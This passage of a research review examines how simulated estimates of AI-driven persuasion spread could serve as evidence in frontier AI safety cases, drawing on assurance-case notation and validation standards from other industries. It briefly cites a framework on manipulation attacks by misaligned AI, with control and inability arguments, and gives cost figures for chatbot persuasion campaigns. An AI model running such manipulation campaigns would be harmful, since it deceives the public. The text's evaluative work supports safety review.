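Platform data are more useful for estimating whom a sharer reaches. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) took the connections between its simulated voters from Twitter and their demographics from the US census. Real networks are very uneven, so an average such as "50 people per sharer" can mislead. In Italian Twitter data on COVID-19 vaccines, five of some 74,000 users accounted for about 65% of the reshares of low-quality content one day after a chosen reference date, and for about 40% after 120 days. How a campaign spreads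 therefore depends heavily on whether it persuades one of these users.

### A rule-based simulation of a platform's response

Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) used those Italian data to build an agent-based model in *If It Looks Like a User*, to study what happens when a platform bans the worst spreaders of misinformation. Their main input was a record of 819,952 posts and reshares over 306 days. They fitted the simulated users' activity and the mix of reliable and unreliable content to this record, judging reliability by the websites that posts linked to.

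At each step, an active user writes a post or reshares one from a feed that mixes followed accounts with trending content. The simulation records every post and reshare, and the researchers use this record to calculate the daily proportion of low-quality content. They used networks of 90,000 accounts to compare the model with the real data and networks of 50,000 to test bans.

The researchers simulated banning the five top-ranked spreaders on day 186. They first estimated the effect in the usual way, by taking a finished run without a ban and deleting those accounts' activity after that day. With the most effective ranking method, the share of low-quality content fell by 7.5 percentage points. When the ban took effect during the run, the share fell by only 5.9 points, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality sources instead. This reaction cancelled about 21% of the expected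 benefit.

A developer who calculates a safeguard's benefit while holding everyone's behaviour fixed may make the same mistake. But the size of the reaction comes from the model's rules, and the researchers had no real ban to compare it with. Their model also has no variable for belief. Users see content and reshare it, so the model can estimate how far a campaign's posts travel but not how many people the campaign convinces.

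*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) describes an earlier simulator in which rival LLM agents send influence and counter-influence messages to a population. Each simulated person has a numerical opinion and responds only to views fairly close to it. In such a design, the strength of the opposition depends largely on what the modeller allows it to do.

Users can also resist. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, but their use did not measurably fall during the eight weeks.

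### An LLM-based simulation of an influence campaign

The simulator that Olejnik and colleagues built does include beliefs. Its inputs are a description of each civilian, a network of who follows whom, rules for the feed, a target for the campaign and a rule for changing beliefs. Each experiment with 10,000 civilians consisted of 13 runs with the campaign and 13 without. One larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts, served to show that the system works at that size.

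When a civilian encounters a post, a second use of the LLM judges whether the post is relevant to the belief in question, which way it points, how persuasive it is and how confident the judge is in its reading. A formula then moves the civilian's belief on the 0-to-10 scale:

shift = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

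The judge supplies the persuasiveness, direction and confidence. The other factors come from the civilian's current state and the researchers' settings. Because the formula multiplies these factors, doubling the update rate doubles the shift from every exposure, except at the ends of the scale. The researchers chose that rate before the run and have not calibrated it against human data. The formula also has no term for forgetting, so a civilian's belief doesn't change between exposures, whereas people in the trials lost roughly half or more of the effect within about a month.

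The simulation records every exposure, so we can see why one campaign did better than another. In the campaign against public institutions, which moved opinion furthest, about 90% of exposures changed a civilian's belief, compared with 34% in the campaign on trust in Russia and 29% in the one on support for eating insects. Much of the difference between campaigns therefore depends on how an LLM interpreted the posts.

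LLM behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the scenario. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* describes a test in which GPT-5.2 received the same character description in two formats. Its cooperation rate in a repeated game differed by 76 percentage points between the formats, while another model's differed by only 1 point. In the worked example, a shift of 2 percentage points in the share who pass a message on is enough to push R to 1.

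### Adding exposure and cost

Some researchers have combined persuasive effect with exposure without simulating a population. Chen and colleagues calculated a campaign's cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of one contact by the chance that the contact changes a vote. For chatbots they used an effect of 5 percentage points, roughly what remained five weeks after the conversations in their first trial. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to measure the cost of getting someone to talk to a chatbot.

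| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The comparison depends heavily on how much of a video's effect in a survey is assumed to survive in a real campaign. The researchers asked 12 experts for this figure. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

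Chen and colleagues' figures on scale are more informative about risk. The survey panel has about 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The same rate among 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. That is small for a country but could decide a close election, and Chen and colleagues expect this limit on scale to weaken as more people use chatbots.

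The calculation counts only the people whom the campaign persuades directly. If each of them started a chain like the one in the worked example, the campaign would persuade ten people for every one it persuaded directly, and the cost per person persuaded would fall from $74 to $7.40. With R at 0.98, it would be about $1.50. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the people they persuaded then persuaded anyone else.

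## Is a simulated spread estimate evidence for a claim or only context?

A simulated spread estimate is evidence if a claim in the safety case would lose support without it, and context if it only defines what a claim covers. If a developer uses a simulation to decide which test score counts as safe, the conclusion depends on the simulation, so the estimate is evidence even if the safety case lists it as background.

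Work on frontier AI safety cases has focused on weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned models, but safety engineers have detailed conventions for separating evidence from context.

### Roles in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw a safety argument as a diagram. It dates from the early 1990s, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Each claim appears in a rectangle, and arrows connect it to whatever supports or qualifies it. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) defines the elements that could represent a spread estimate.

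| Element | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Supports the claim above it |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim | Applies to the whole argument below the claim |
| Assumption | A statement deliberately left without support | Must be true for the claim to hold |
| Justification | The reason for including a claim or wording it in a certain way | Applies only where it is attached |

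Solid arrowheads show support, and hollow ones show context. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against confusing the two. In its example, an engineer claims that a system fails less than once in a million years and attaches a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, as context. The fault tree is the reason to believe the claim, so it should be a solution. A statement that no single cause can disable several parts at once should be an assumption, since the claim depends on it and nobody has supported it.

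### From what the evidence measured to what it means

Another common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, has a similar structure, with an argument explaining each step from evidence to claim. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter version in which each reasoning step should be deductive where possible, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true.

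*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two steps by which evidence enters such an argument. The first establishes "something measured", such as the fact that engineers reviewed a system's requirements. The second establishes "something useful", such as the claim that the requirements are correct. The second step usually needs a side-claim, an extra claim that makes the inference valid, which the developer must also support or declare an assumption.

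Their best example comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force examined planes returning from combat and found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, where there were fewer holes, because the counts came only from planes that had survived and so showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home. The counts were accurate, but it was a mistake to read them as a reason to armour the fuselage.

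A spread estimate requires a similar inference, from simulated people to real ones, but it can still count as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby count experiments on models of a system's environment as evidence, and they let developers do complex calculations outside the safety case and cite the results in it. The developer still has to justify trusting the method and the tools.

### A hypothetical argument about release

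The hypothetical argument below is mainly an argument from inability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake et al., 2025) sets out a safety case framework that allows three types of argument: inability, control and trustworthiness.

- Top claim: releasing this model does not materially increase large-scale harmful manipulation.
  - Context: for a campaign, an increase is material if it changes the minds of at least 1,000 additional people.
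  - Coverage claim: direct conversations and organised campaigns, as the safety case describes them, are the only routes that could matter.
  - Conversation claim: people who talk to the model directly do not suffer a material increase in manipulation.
  - Campaign claim: a campaign that uses the model changes fewer than 1,000 more minds than the same campaign with today's public models.

The limit of 1,000 is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which no simulation can supply. The other figures can come from the chain calculation in the previous section, which stands in here for a full simulation. Suppose today's public models convince 5% of the people a message reaches and the new model convinces 6%. As before, each sharer reaches 50 people, and 18% of those convinced pass the message on. A campaign that starts with 100 accounts convinces about 455 people with a public model and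 about 652 with the new one, so the spread estimate is an increase of about 200 people.

### The estimate as evidence for the campaign claim

The most direct use of the estimate is as a solution under the campaign claim. What the developer has measured is that the new model adds about 200 changed minds in the simulation. What the safety case needs is that it would add fewer than 1,000 in a real population. To get from one to the other, the developer has to support several further claims:

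- The program correctly carries out the calculation its designers intended.
- Real people change their minds and share messages at about the simulated rates, including when the message comes from a friend.
- The simulated network and feed resemble those of the platforms a campaign would use.
- Real campaigners would not do much better than the simulated ones, for instance by changing tactics or using more accounts.
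- The remaining errors could not together turn an increase of 200 into one of 1,000.

If the developer withdraws the simulation, the campaign claim loses its support, and so does the top claim, which depends on every claim below it being true. A reviewer can see this gap in the diagram. A second simulation might not fill it, because two items of evidence offer less assurance than they seem to if both start from the same flawed model, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out. Two simulations that both assume an 18% sharing rate would have this problem if that rate were wrong.

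Reviewers can also attack the estimate while it is still in place. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the argument, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a real campaign that used the model and changed 5,000 more minds than earlier ones. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as a discovery that the result depends on how the program words its prompts. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but finds a flaw in the inference, for example because the simulation represents Britain and the company will release the model in India. (Usage varies. Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for insufficient evidence as well.)

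The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that reviewers can easily challenge valid evidence when the problem is the inference drawn from it. The simulation did produce an increase of 200, and most objections concern the inference from that result to real people. More careful programming would not answer those objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater in writing, with the reasons for raising or dismissing it and the assumptions behind it. One of its examples is a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim.

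*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about cyber misuse, treats the top claim as unsupported until the assessors have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. When they weigh the evidence, they set accepted doubts aside and consider what is left. Evidence that monitoring detects misuse is still worth something even if they doubt that it does so quickly enough. But if the doubt is whether simulated people respond like real ones, nothing is left that bears on a real population. Bloomfield and Rushby allow residual doubts only where the assessors are confident that they would not change the decision, and a doubt about whether the simulation matches real people could change it.

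### The estimate as context for the scenarios

The developer could instead use the estimate as context, to describe the campaigns that the safety case covers. The scenario would be a campaign of up to 100 accounts, which the simulation suggests could convince about 650 people. The campaign claim would also change, perhaps to the claim that the developer detects and shuts down such campaigns before they get under way. Evidence for this could come from exercises in which testers ran mock campaigns against the developer's monitoring.

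This version needs evidence that the monitoring works and that the scenario resembles what real campaigners would do. The coverage claim also matters more, because a developer can make almost any system look safe by narrowing the conditions, as in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's example of a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".

If the developer withdraws the simulation, the scenario loses its figure of 650 people but can still refer to campaigns of up to 100 accounts. The evidence about monitoring is unaffected. If records of past campaigns show that 100 accounts is a realistic size, the top claim keeps its support, and the estimate was only context.

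The estimate becomes evidence if the developer used the simulation to justify leaving something out. Suppose the monitoring exercises ignored campaigns of fewer than 20 accounts because, in the simulation, each would convince at most about 130 people. The coverage claim then depends on that figure. Without the simulation, nobody has shown that small campaigns are harmless, and many could run at once. The developer should list the estimate as a solution under the coverage claim, even if it first appeared in a description of scenarios.

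To help check such cases, GSN lets an author attach a separate confidence argument to a context arrow, and lets a reviewer formally challenge a context, assumption or justification. These tools help only if someone notices that the context matters.

### The estimate as the reason for a threshold

Dependence on a simulation is hardest to see when the simulation determines a pass mark. Suppose the developer replaces the campaign claim with an easier one to test, that the model convinces no more than 8% of participants in a trial with people. The trial finds 6%, so the claim is true. The trial is the solution, and it is good evidence. A justification beside the claim explains that the developer chose 8% because it is about the highest rate at which the simulated increase stays below 1,000.

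A justification in GSN doesn't need support of its own. In a mapping from GSN to a standard data model for safety arguments, the SCSC classifies a justification as a claim declared "axiomatic". A reviewer who follows only the solid arrows, which mark support, will find a claim, a human trial and a comfortable margin, but not the justification.

The table shows how much the threshold depends on one input, the share of convinced people who pass the message on.

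| Share who pass it on | Additional minds changed by the new model | Highest acceptable persuasion rate | Result for a model at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | about 200 | 8.0% | pass |
| 25% | about 530 | 6.4% | pass |
| 30% | 2,000 | 5.7% | fail |

The trial result is the same in every row. What changes the outcome is a sharing rate that the trial did not measure.

If the developer withdraws the simulation, the model still convinces no more than 8% of participants, but there is no longer a reason to think that 8% is safe. The diagram looks intact even though the top claim has lost its support. To fix this, the developer should write the missing step as a claim: "a model that convinces no more than 8% of participants in the trial adds fewer than 1,000 changed minds to a campaign". The estimate then becomes a solution under that claim, and the developer must supply all the supporting claims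 that would be needed if the estimate were used directly as evidence.

A developer can also choose a threshold without a simulation, such as requiring that the new model be no more persuasive than today's public models. That threshold would need a different supporting claim to address a model that is no more persuasive but cheaper to run.

The problem may already exist. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro does not explain how the company chose its alert threshold for persuasion, so an outsider can't tell whether the report's conclusion depended on any estimate of spread.

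### How frontier AI developers use the safety-case tradition

Feakins and colleagues argue that work on frontier AI safety cases departs too far from the methods of the industries it cites as precedents. The main reason for adopting safety cases in AI is their record in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. That record is weak evidence of how well AI developers' own safety cases will work if the developers don't adopt the techniques behind it.

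One of their examples is a published sketch that places evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. A developer who put a spread estimate directly under the campaign claim would make the same mistake.

They also object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. They write that a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to cover development, release and the period afterwards. A spread estimate could be used at each stage. Early in development, it could help a developer decide which persuasive abilities to limit in training, and after release the developer could compare the estimate's predictions with real campaigns.

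A safety case can also become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Simulations are vulnerable to this because they have many adjustable settings. A developer who knows that the limit is 1,000 could keep swapping one plausible assumption for another until the result falls below it. Fixing the settings before the first run and reporting every run would make that harder.

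Feakins and colleagues offer their own GSN diagram for two hazards: dangerous information about weapons, and models that only appear to share their developers' aims. The diagram is far more explicit than a list of test results, but it does not solve the threshold problem. Many of its evidence items are placeholders, such as an "X% decrease" in harmful outputs. They support claims that the controls are "sufficient", but the diagram does not show how large X must be. In a persuasion case, a developer might well turn to a simulation for that number.

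In their critique, they compare methods but don't test whether writing safety cases their way helps catch more problems. Their point about missing arguments still holds, because a reviewer can't assess an inference that nobody has written down.

### Is a simulation an inference or an experiment?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge a simulation provides. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue that a simulation could tell us about the world only through discovery, which requires observing the system in question, or through inference, which draws conclusions from what we already know. A simulation doesn't observe the system it represents, so they conclude that it must be an inference, however long and complicated.

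Beisbart and Norton mainly discuss simulations that use random numbers, as most social simulations do. They argue that a good simulation gives almost the same answer whichever source of random numbers it uses, so the random draws are not discoveries about the world, though they can look like it because nobody knows the results in advance. In one of their examples, a calculation of π/4 gives 0.816 with 100 random numbers and 0.78505 with 10,000, close to the true value of 0.78540. The additional numbers reduce the sampling error but add no knowledge of the world.

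On this view, a spread estimate's result is no better supported than its premises. In the hypothetical estimate, the persuasion rates are well supported if they come from a well-run trial, and platform data could support the figure of 50 contacts. But nobody has measured the 18% sharing rate, and running the simulation a thousand more times would not provide evidence for it. The estimate can still be informative, because people cannot easily work out what their assumptions imply. However, the developer should list the premises as claims in the safety case, each with its own evidence, so that a reviewer can find the weakest.

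Others see simulations as closer to experiments. Beisbart and Norton report that Michael Dietrich found the same basic structure in simulations and controlled experiments, and that Paul Humphreys placed simulations between experiments and numerical methods. In a direct reply, *Why computer simulations are not inferences*, Boge accepts that simulations follow the logic of valid arguments but denies that people use or learn from them in the same way as arguments. He calls them "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. Beisbart later offered a partial reconciliation, in which simulations are not experiments but can model possible ones.

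The experimental view doesn't reduce the work a safety case requires, though it may sound more favourable to a developer. An experiment on a surrogate measures only the surrogate, so the developer still needs a claim that it resembles real people in the relevant respects, just as a researcher who tests a drug on mice needs a reason to expect similar effects in humans. The choice of view does change which kind of support seems natural. If the simulation is an inference, a reviewer will examine its premises one by one, but if it is a surrogate experiment, the reviewer will want to compare its overall behaviour with that of people.

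Agent-based models fit the first description well because a reviewer can read their rules. LLM-simulated populations fit it less well because nobody can list the premises behind an LLM's output that a simulated person shares a post. Beisbart and Norton's answer is that an argument doesn't have to be comprehensible to humans, and that mathematicians accept some computer-assisted proofs that no person can follow in full. That may settle the philosophical point, but a safety reviewer still has to judge whether the premises are true.

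Replacing one LLM with another can also change a simulation's result, unlike replacing one source of random numbers with another. In the robustness test described in the previous section, a change of format transformed one model's behaviour but barely affected another's. Running such a simulation therefore lets researchers discover how a particular LLM behaves. That behaviour is evidence about a human population only as far as the inference from the LLM to people holds.

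### Adequate for which purpose?

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. It makes little sense to ask whether a model is true, because nearly all models contain simplifications that their makers know to be false. One successful prediction also does not justify trusting a model in general.

Parker distinguishes two senses of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose that time, which can happen by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose when certain users apply it in a certain way under certain conditions. One of her examples is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether a storm will push water above dangerous levels within 48 hours.

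A safety case needs spread estimates from a method shown to be reliable, because a developer can't know before release whether a particular prediction will happen to be right. Reliability is hard to show for these estimates. Hurricanes recur, so forecasters can count how often they were right, but a developer has no comparable series of campaigns run with and without its new model.

On this view, the simulation has a different task in each part of the hypothetical argument. As evidence for the campaign claim, it has to predict correctly whether the increase would stay below 1,000, even if the figure of 200 is wrong. As a source of scenarios, it only has to suggest campaigns worth testing, and a crude model may be enough for that. To set a threshold, it has to find the persuasion rate at which the increase reaches 1,000, and results change quickly near that rate. In the example, raising the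 rate from 8% to 10% increases the number of people convinced from about 1,430 to 5,000. A simulation that is good enough to suggest scenarios could therefore be too inaccurate to set the threshold.

Climate scientists already judge models by the purpose they are used for. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

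Parker's approach is harder to apply when the people who use information did not produce it. Wallis (2026) makes this objection about scientific data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, with an example from research on microbes. The same difficulty arises when a developer takes a persuasion rate from one team's trial and a network from another team's platform study. Neither team was thinking about a release decision, and both may know too little about the safety case to judge whether their data suit it.

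The same applies to a simulator built for research, such as the one by Olejnik and colleagues. A developer who used it to support a release would have to show that it is adequate for this new purpose, which involves different users and higher stakes.

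## How do safety standards in other industries treat evidence from models?

Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and automated vehicles let developers support a safety claim with results from a model, but developers must check the model against the real system. The more a decision depends on the model, the more thorough the checks must be. None of these rules was written for persuasion, so they apply to a spread estimate only by analogy.

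### Nuclear plants

Operators of British nuclear plants must have an adequate safety case as a condition of their licence. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it using the Safety Assessment Principles, which ONR last revised in 2020. ONR took comments on a draft of a new edition until September 2026 and aimed to publish the final version in December. The draft shortens the part on models but keeps its main requirements.

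ONR judges each use of a calculation method separately rather than approving methods in general, so a program that is good enough for one safety case may not be good enough for another. Under the principles, operators should compare a model with experience, experiments or tests wherever they can. The tests should match expected plant conditions as closely as possible. Operators who can't test the whole model may test it part by part. They also have to state the limits within which the model applies and justify any extrapolation beyond their data.

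ONR's *Assurance of validity of data and models*, an April 2026 guide for inspectors, describes how nuclear operators usually validate their models. They rank the physical processes that matter most in an accident and then show what test data exist for each. Separate effects tests isolate one process, and integral effects tests show how the processes work together. Good agreement between the model and an integral test adds confidence, but the operator still has to validate the important parts of the model.

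Persuasion research already has good separate effects tests in trials that measure how much one conversation changes a belief. The equivalent of an integral test would be a campaign in a real population, with a reliable count of the people it persuaded.

If experiments are impossible or impractical, ONR may accept a comparison with another calculation method. The other method must have been developed independently and differ enough in its mathematics or physics to make the comparison worthwhile. By this standard, two simulated populations that run on the same LLM would be a poor check on each other. The 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* adds that operators should state where AI substantially influenced the analysis, which would cover any LLM-simulated population.

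The guide also warns inspectors that people can tune a model to fit the data, select favourable data, or repeat an analysis until it gives the answer they want. It favours blind tests, in which the modellers don't know the experimental result in advance, but says they are rare.

ONR pays particular attention to cliff-edge effects, where a small change in an input makes the outcome disproportionately worse. The chain calculation for spread has a cliff edge at R = 1. In the hypothetical safety case from the previous section, the increase of about 200 changed minds would exceed the limit of 1,000 if the sharing rate were 28% instead of 18%. An operator whose sensitivity studies found a similar effect would have to give ONR a more robust justification.

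The principles also tell inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about small refinements that bring a number just under a target, and to take a pessimistic view of any estimate that only just meets one. A developer would not make a release any safer by revising a spread estimate from 1,020 to 980.

### Medical devices

The most explicit procedure is V&V 40 (for "verification and validation"), a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. Under this standard, how much checking a model needs depends on what people will use the model for and what could go wrong, as Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues explain in *In silico trials* (2021). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its own guidance on the standard, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

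The procedure starts with the question of interest, the specific question that the model will help answer. The FDA wants a question about the real world that is narrower than "Is the device safe?", such as whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load that engineers expect.

Next, the developer states the context of use, meaning the model's role in answering the question. The statement covers what the model represents, how the developer will use its output, and what other evidence there will be. (This differs from context in a GSN diagram. A model can be the main evidence for a claim, and its context of use then records that fact.)

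The context of use helps determine the model risk, which is the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk has two components:

- Model influence is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence. It is high if the simulation is the only evidence.
- Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. It could range from a minor inconvenience for a patient to death. The FDA recommends considering how likely the harm is as well as how severe.

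The developer then sets a goal for each credibility factor on a list, with higher goals for higher model risk. One factor is the number of physical samples in the validation tests, with levels that rise from a single sample to several, then to enough for statistical conclusions. No formula converts a risk rating into a level, so developers must use judgement. The FDA's guidance doesn't set levels either, and it recommends that companies present their plan before they carry it out.

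The checks cover verification, validation and applicability. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, which requires no real-world data. Validation compares the model's output with real observations and must account for the uncertainty in both. Applicability is how closely the validation tests match the context of use. For example, a model validated on small implants under light loads is less reliable for large implants under heavy loads. Finally, the developer judges whether all this evidence is enough for the stated use.

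*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applied the procedure to one model in two roles. The model calculates how titanium plates for broken ribs bend under load. In the first role, it was the only evidence that a plate with more screw holes would perform as well as the existing design. In the second, it supplemented physical tests of plates with a new shape. Park and Lee rated the consequence of a wrong decision as medium in both roles, because it could mean injury or another operation. They rated the model's influence as high in the first role and medium in the second.

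The model's predictions were within 5% of the results of physical bending tests. It predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%, but Park and Lee did not test plates with extra holes to confirm this. For the supplementary role, they accepted errors of up to 10%. They chose to run the stricter checks for both roles, so their study is more useful as an example of how to rate risk than as evidence of how much work a lower rating saves. Even when the model was the only evidence for the new design, physical tests on a very similar plate supported the model.

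Developers sometimes can't carry out the validation that a risk rating calls for. Slides on the IMAG wiki, *ASME V&V 40 model simulation standard*, advise them to consider redefining the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the goals. This can mean giving the model a smaller role in the decision.

### Which kinds of model the FDA's guidance covers

V&V 40 tacitly assumes that developers will validate a model with well-controlled laboratory tests, as FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) explained in a webinar on the guidance. The FDA's version allows more kinds of evidence and sorts them into eight categories. One category, population-based validation, suits simulations of many patients. The developer compares the simulated group with statistics from the real population instead of checking each simulated patient against a real one. Someone validating a social simulation could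 do the same.

Other categories of evidence need less direct comparison. They include how well the model fits the data it was adjusted to, behaviour that emerges from the model, and reasons to find the model plausible. The FDA recommends that a submission include validation or some other evidence that the model can reproduce real-world behaviour, and these categories can count towards that. The evidence must still be adequate for the model risk, and plausibility is weak support when a social simulation is the only basis for a serious decision.

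The guidance also applies only to models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics or a known biological mechanism. It excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models. An agent-based model at least resembles a first-principles model in form, because its rules specify how one event causes another. An LLM-simulated population is much closer to the models the guidance excludes.

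That exclusion applies to only one document and doesn't mean the FDA rejects all evidence from AI models. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, a law firm's summary of a 2025 draft on AI models in drug regulation, lists the same opening steps: the question of interest, the context of use, and a risk rating based on influence and consequence. The V&V 40 approach therefore doesn't depend on the type of model, though the validation methods may.

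### A spread estimate under V&V 40

In the hypothetical safety case, the question of interest would be whether a campaign of 100 accounts changes at least 1,000 more minds with the new model than with today's public models. The table shows one possible way to rate two uses of the simulation.

| Step | Sole basis for release | One input among several |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The simulated increase of 200 is the only evidence | The simulation selects mock campaigns, and the release depends mainly on whether monitoring stops them |
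| Model influence | High | Medium |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Validation needed | Agreement with measured changes of mind in several real campaigns | Evidence that it identifies the more dangerous campaigns |

#### As the sole basis for release

Verifying a social simulator would be relatively easy. Engineers verify a program by running it on problems with known answers, such as the chain calculation. If every simulated person has the same habits and no contacts in common, and R is 0.9, the simulator should produce an average of 10 sharers for each initial one. Any other result would mean the program has a bug, but passing this test wouldn't show that it represents people accurately.

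For validation, the "samples" would be campaigns and the "test conditions" would be platforms, countries and topics. A high validation goal would require several campaigns under varied conditions. The question is how many minds were changed, so the developer would have to compare that number. Data on shares and views would not fully answer it, because people share things that haven't changed their minds.

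The required accuracy is lower than for the rib plates. If every other input is right, the sharing rate could be about 50% higher than the assumed 18% before the increase reached 1,000. The margin shrinks when several inputs are wrong together. If the sharing rate (22.5%) and the number of contacts per sharer (62.5) are both 25% higher than assumed, the campaign convinces about 1,050 people with a public model and 2,400 with the new one, an increase of about 1,350. A developer might therefore pass with fairly rough data, but even a generous margin is no use without some measurement of the sharing rate.

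#### As one input among several

If the developer can't meet these goals, V&V 40 still allows it to give the simulation a smaller role. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), a worked example of the standard, uses a model to identify the worst-case size of a knee-implant component for fatigue testing. The physical test then shows whether that size is strong enough. A spread simulation could similarly identify the campaigns that would do the most damage, and testers could run mock versions of them against the developer's monitoring.

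The consequence of a wrong release decision stays the same, so the risk falls only because the model has less influence. Some risk remains, because a simulation that overlooks the most dangerous campaign would lead testers to practise against the wrong ones. The developer should at least check whether the simulator would have picked out the most damaging past campaigns, which is an easier test than predicting how many minds each one changed.

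Adding other evidence to a safety case doesn't always reduce the simulation's influence. Suppose the developer presents the simulation alongside a large human trial, which shows that the new model convinces 6% of participants. The trial doesn't measure how many people pass the message on, so the conclusion about spread still depends entirely on the simulation, whose influence on that question is still high. A simulation is supplementary only when the other evidence bears on the same question, as in Park and Lee's supplementary case, where the physical tests measured the same bending performance that the model predicted.

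### Automated driving

The rules for automated vehicles are similar. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers use virtual tests if they show that their simulation tools are credible for the purpose, partly by comparing the tools' results with physical tests. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to have a safety case and, if they cite simulation results in it, to argue that those results are valid.

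Driving is closer to persuasion than a reactor or an implant is, because a traffic simulation has to include people, such as drivers who brake late and pedestrians who step into the road. But a manufacturer can film real traffic and compare it with the simulation, and test cars on public roads with a safety driver. Most encounters last only seconds, so engineers can collect a great many before approval. A belief, by contrast, may spread over weeks through private conversations that no developer can observe.

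### How far the rules transfer to persuasion

All three fields accept evidence from models, require more proof as a model's influence grows, and tie that proof to observations of the real system. The last condition is the hardest for a spread estimate to meet. A company can bend a rib plate to test it before selling it, but it can't measure how many minds a new AI system changes across a society before releasing it. Viceconti and colleagues write that there is "no validation in the absence of comparator data", and direct comparator data for a spread estimate don't exist before release.

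A developer could object that other industries also extrapolate from tests that differ from real use. Viceconti and colleagues describe a model of how bone changes around a hip implant. The model might be validated on synthetic bone in a laboratory, but it has to apply to living patients with different anatomies. They also describe the CiPA initiative, which uses models of the human heart to predict whether a new drug could disturb its rhythm. Laboratories measure the drug's effect on individual ion channels, the tiny gates that control electrical signals in heart cells, and the model calculates their combined effect. Simulating a whole from measured parts is much the same step as simulating a population from a persuasion trial.

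A gap between test and use doesn't disqualify a model, and V&V 40 has an applicability step because such gaps are normal. But heart researchers can also check their whole model against clinical trials that show which drugs have disturbed patients' heart rhythms. Mechanical models rely on physical laws that hold both on the laboratory bench and in the body. No comparable law implies that someone who changes their mind in a paid chat with an AI will then talk to friends about it as often as a simulation assumes.

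Past influence campaigns are the best available substitute. A simulation that reproduced several of them would have passed something like an integral test. How well this result applies to a new model depends on how different the new model is. In the hypothetical case, going from a persuasion rate of 5% to 6% raises R from 0.45 to 0.54, and a simulation that works at 5% has a fair chance of working at 6%. At a persuasion rate of 10%, R is 0.9 and the same campaign convinces about 5,000 people, which is far outside the range of the test. Validation on past campaigns is therefore less useful for large improvements in persuasion, where the developer needs it most, than for small ones.

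Societies also change faster than reactors do, so a simulation that matched the campaigns of 2024 may be wrong about those of 2026. Platforms alter their feeds, users become warier after a scandal, and campaigners adopt new tactics and look for weaknesses in the safeguards. ONR expects operators to update their analyses as a plant ages, but ageing doesn't involve this kind of deliberate adaptation.

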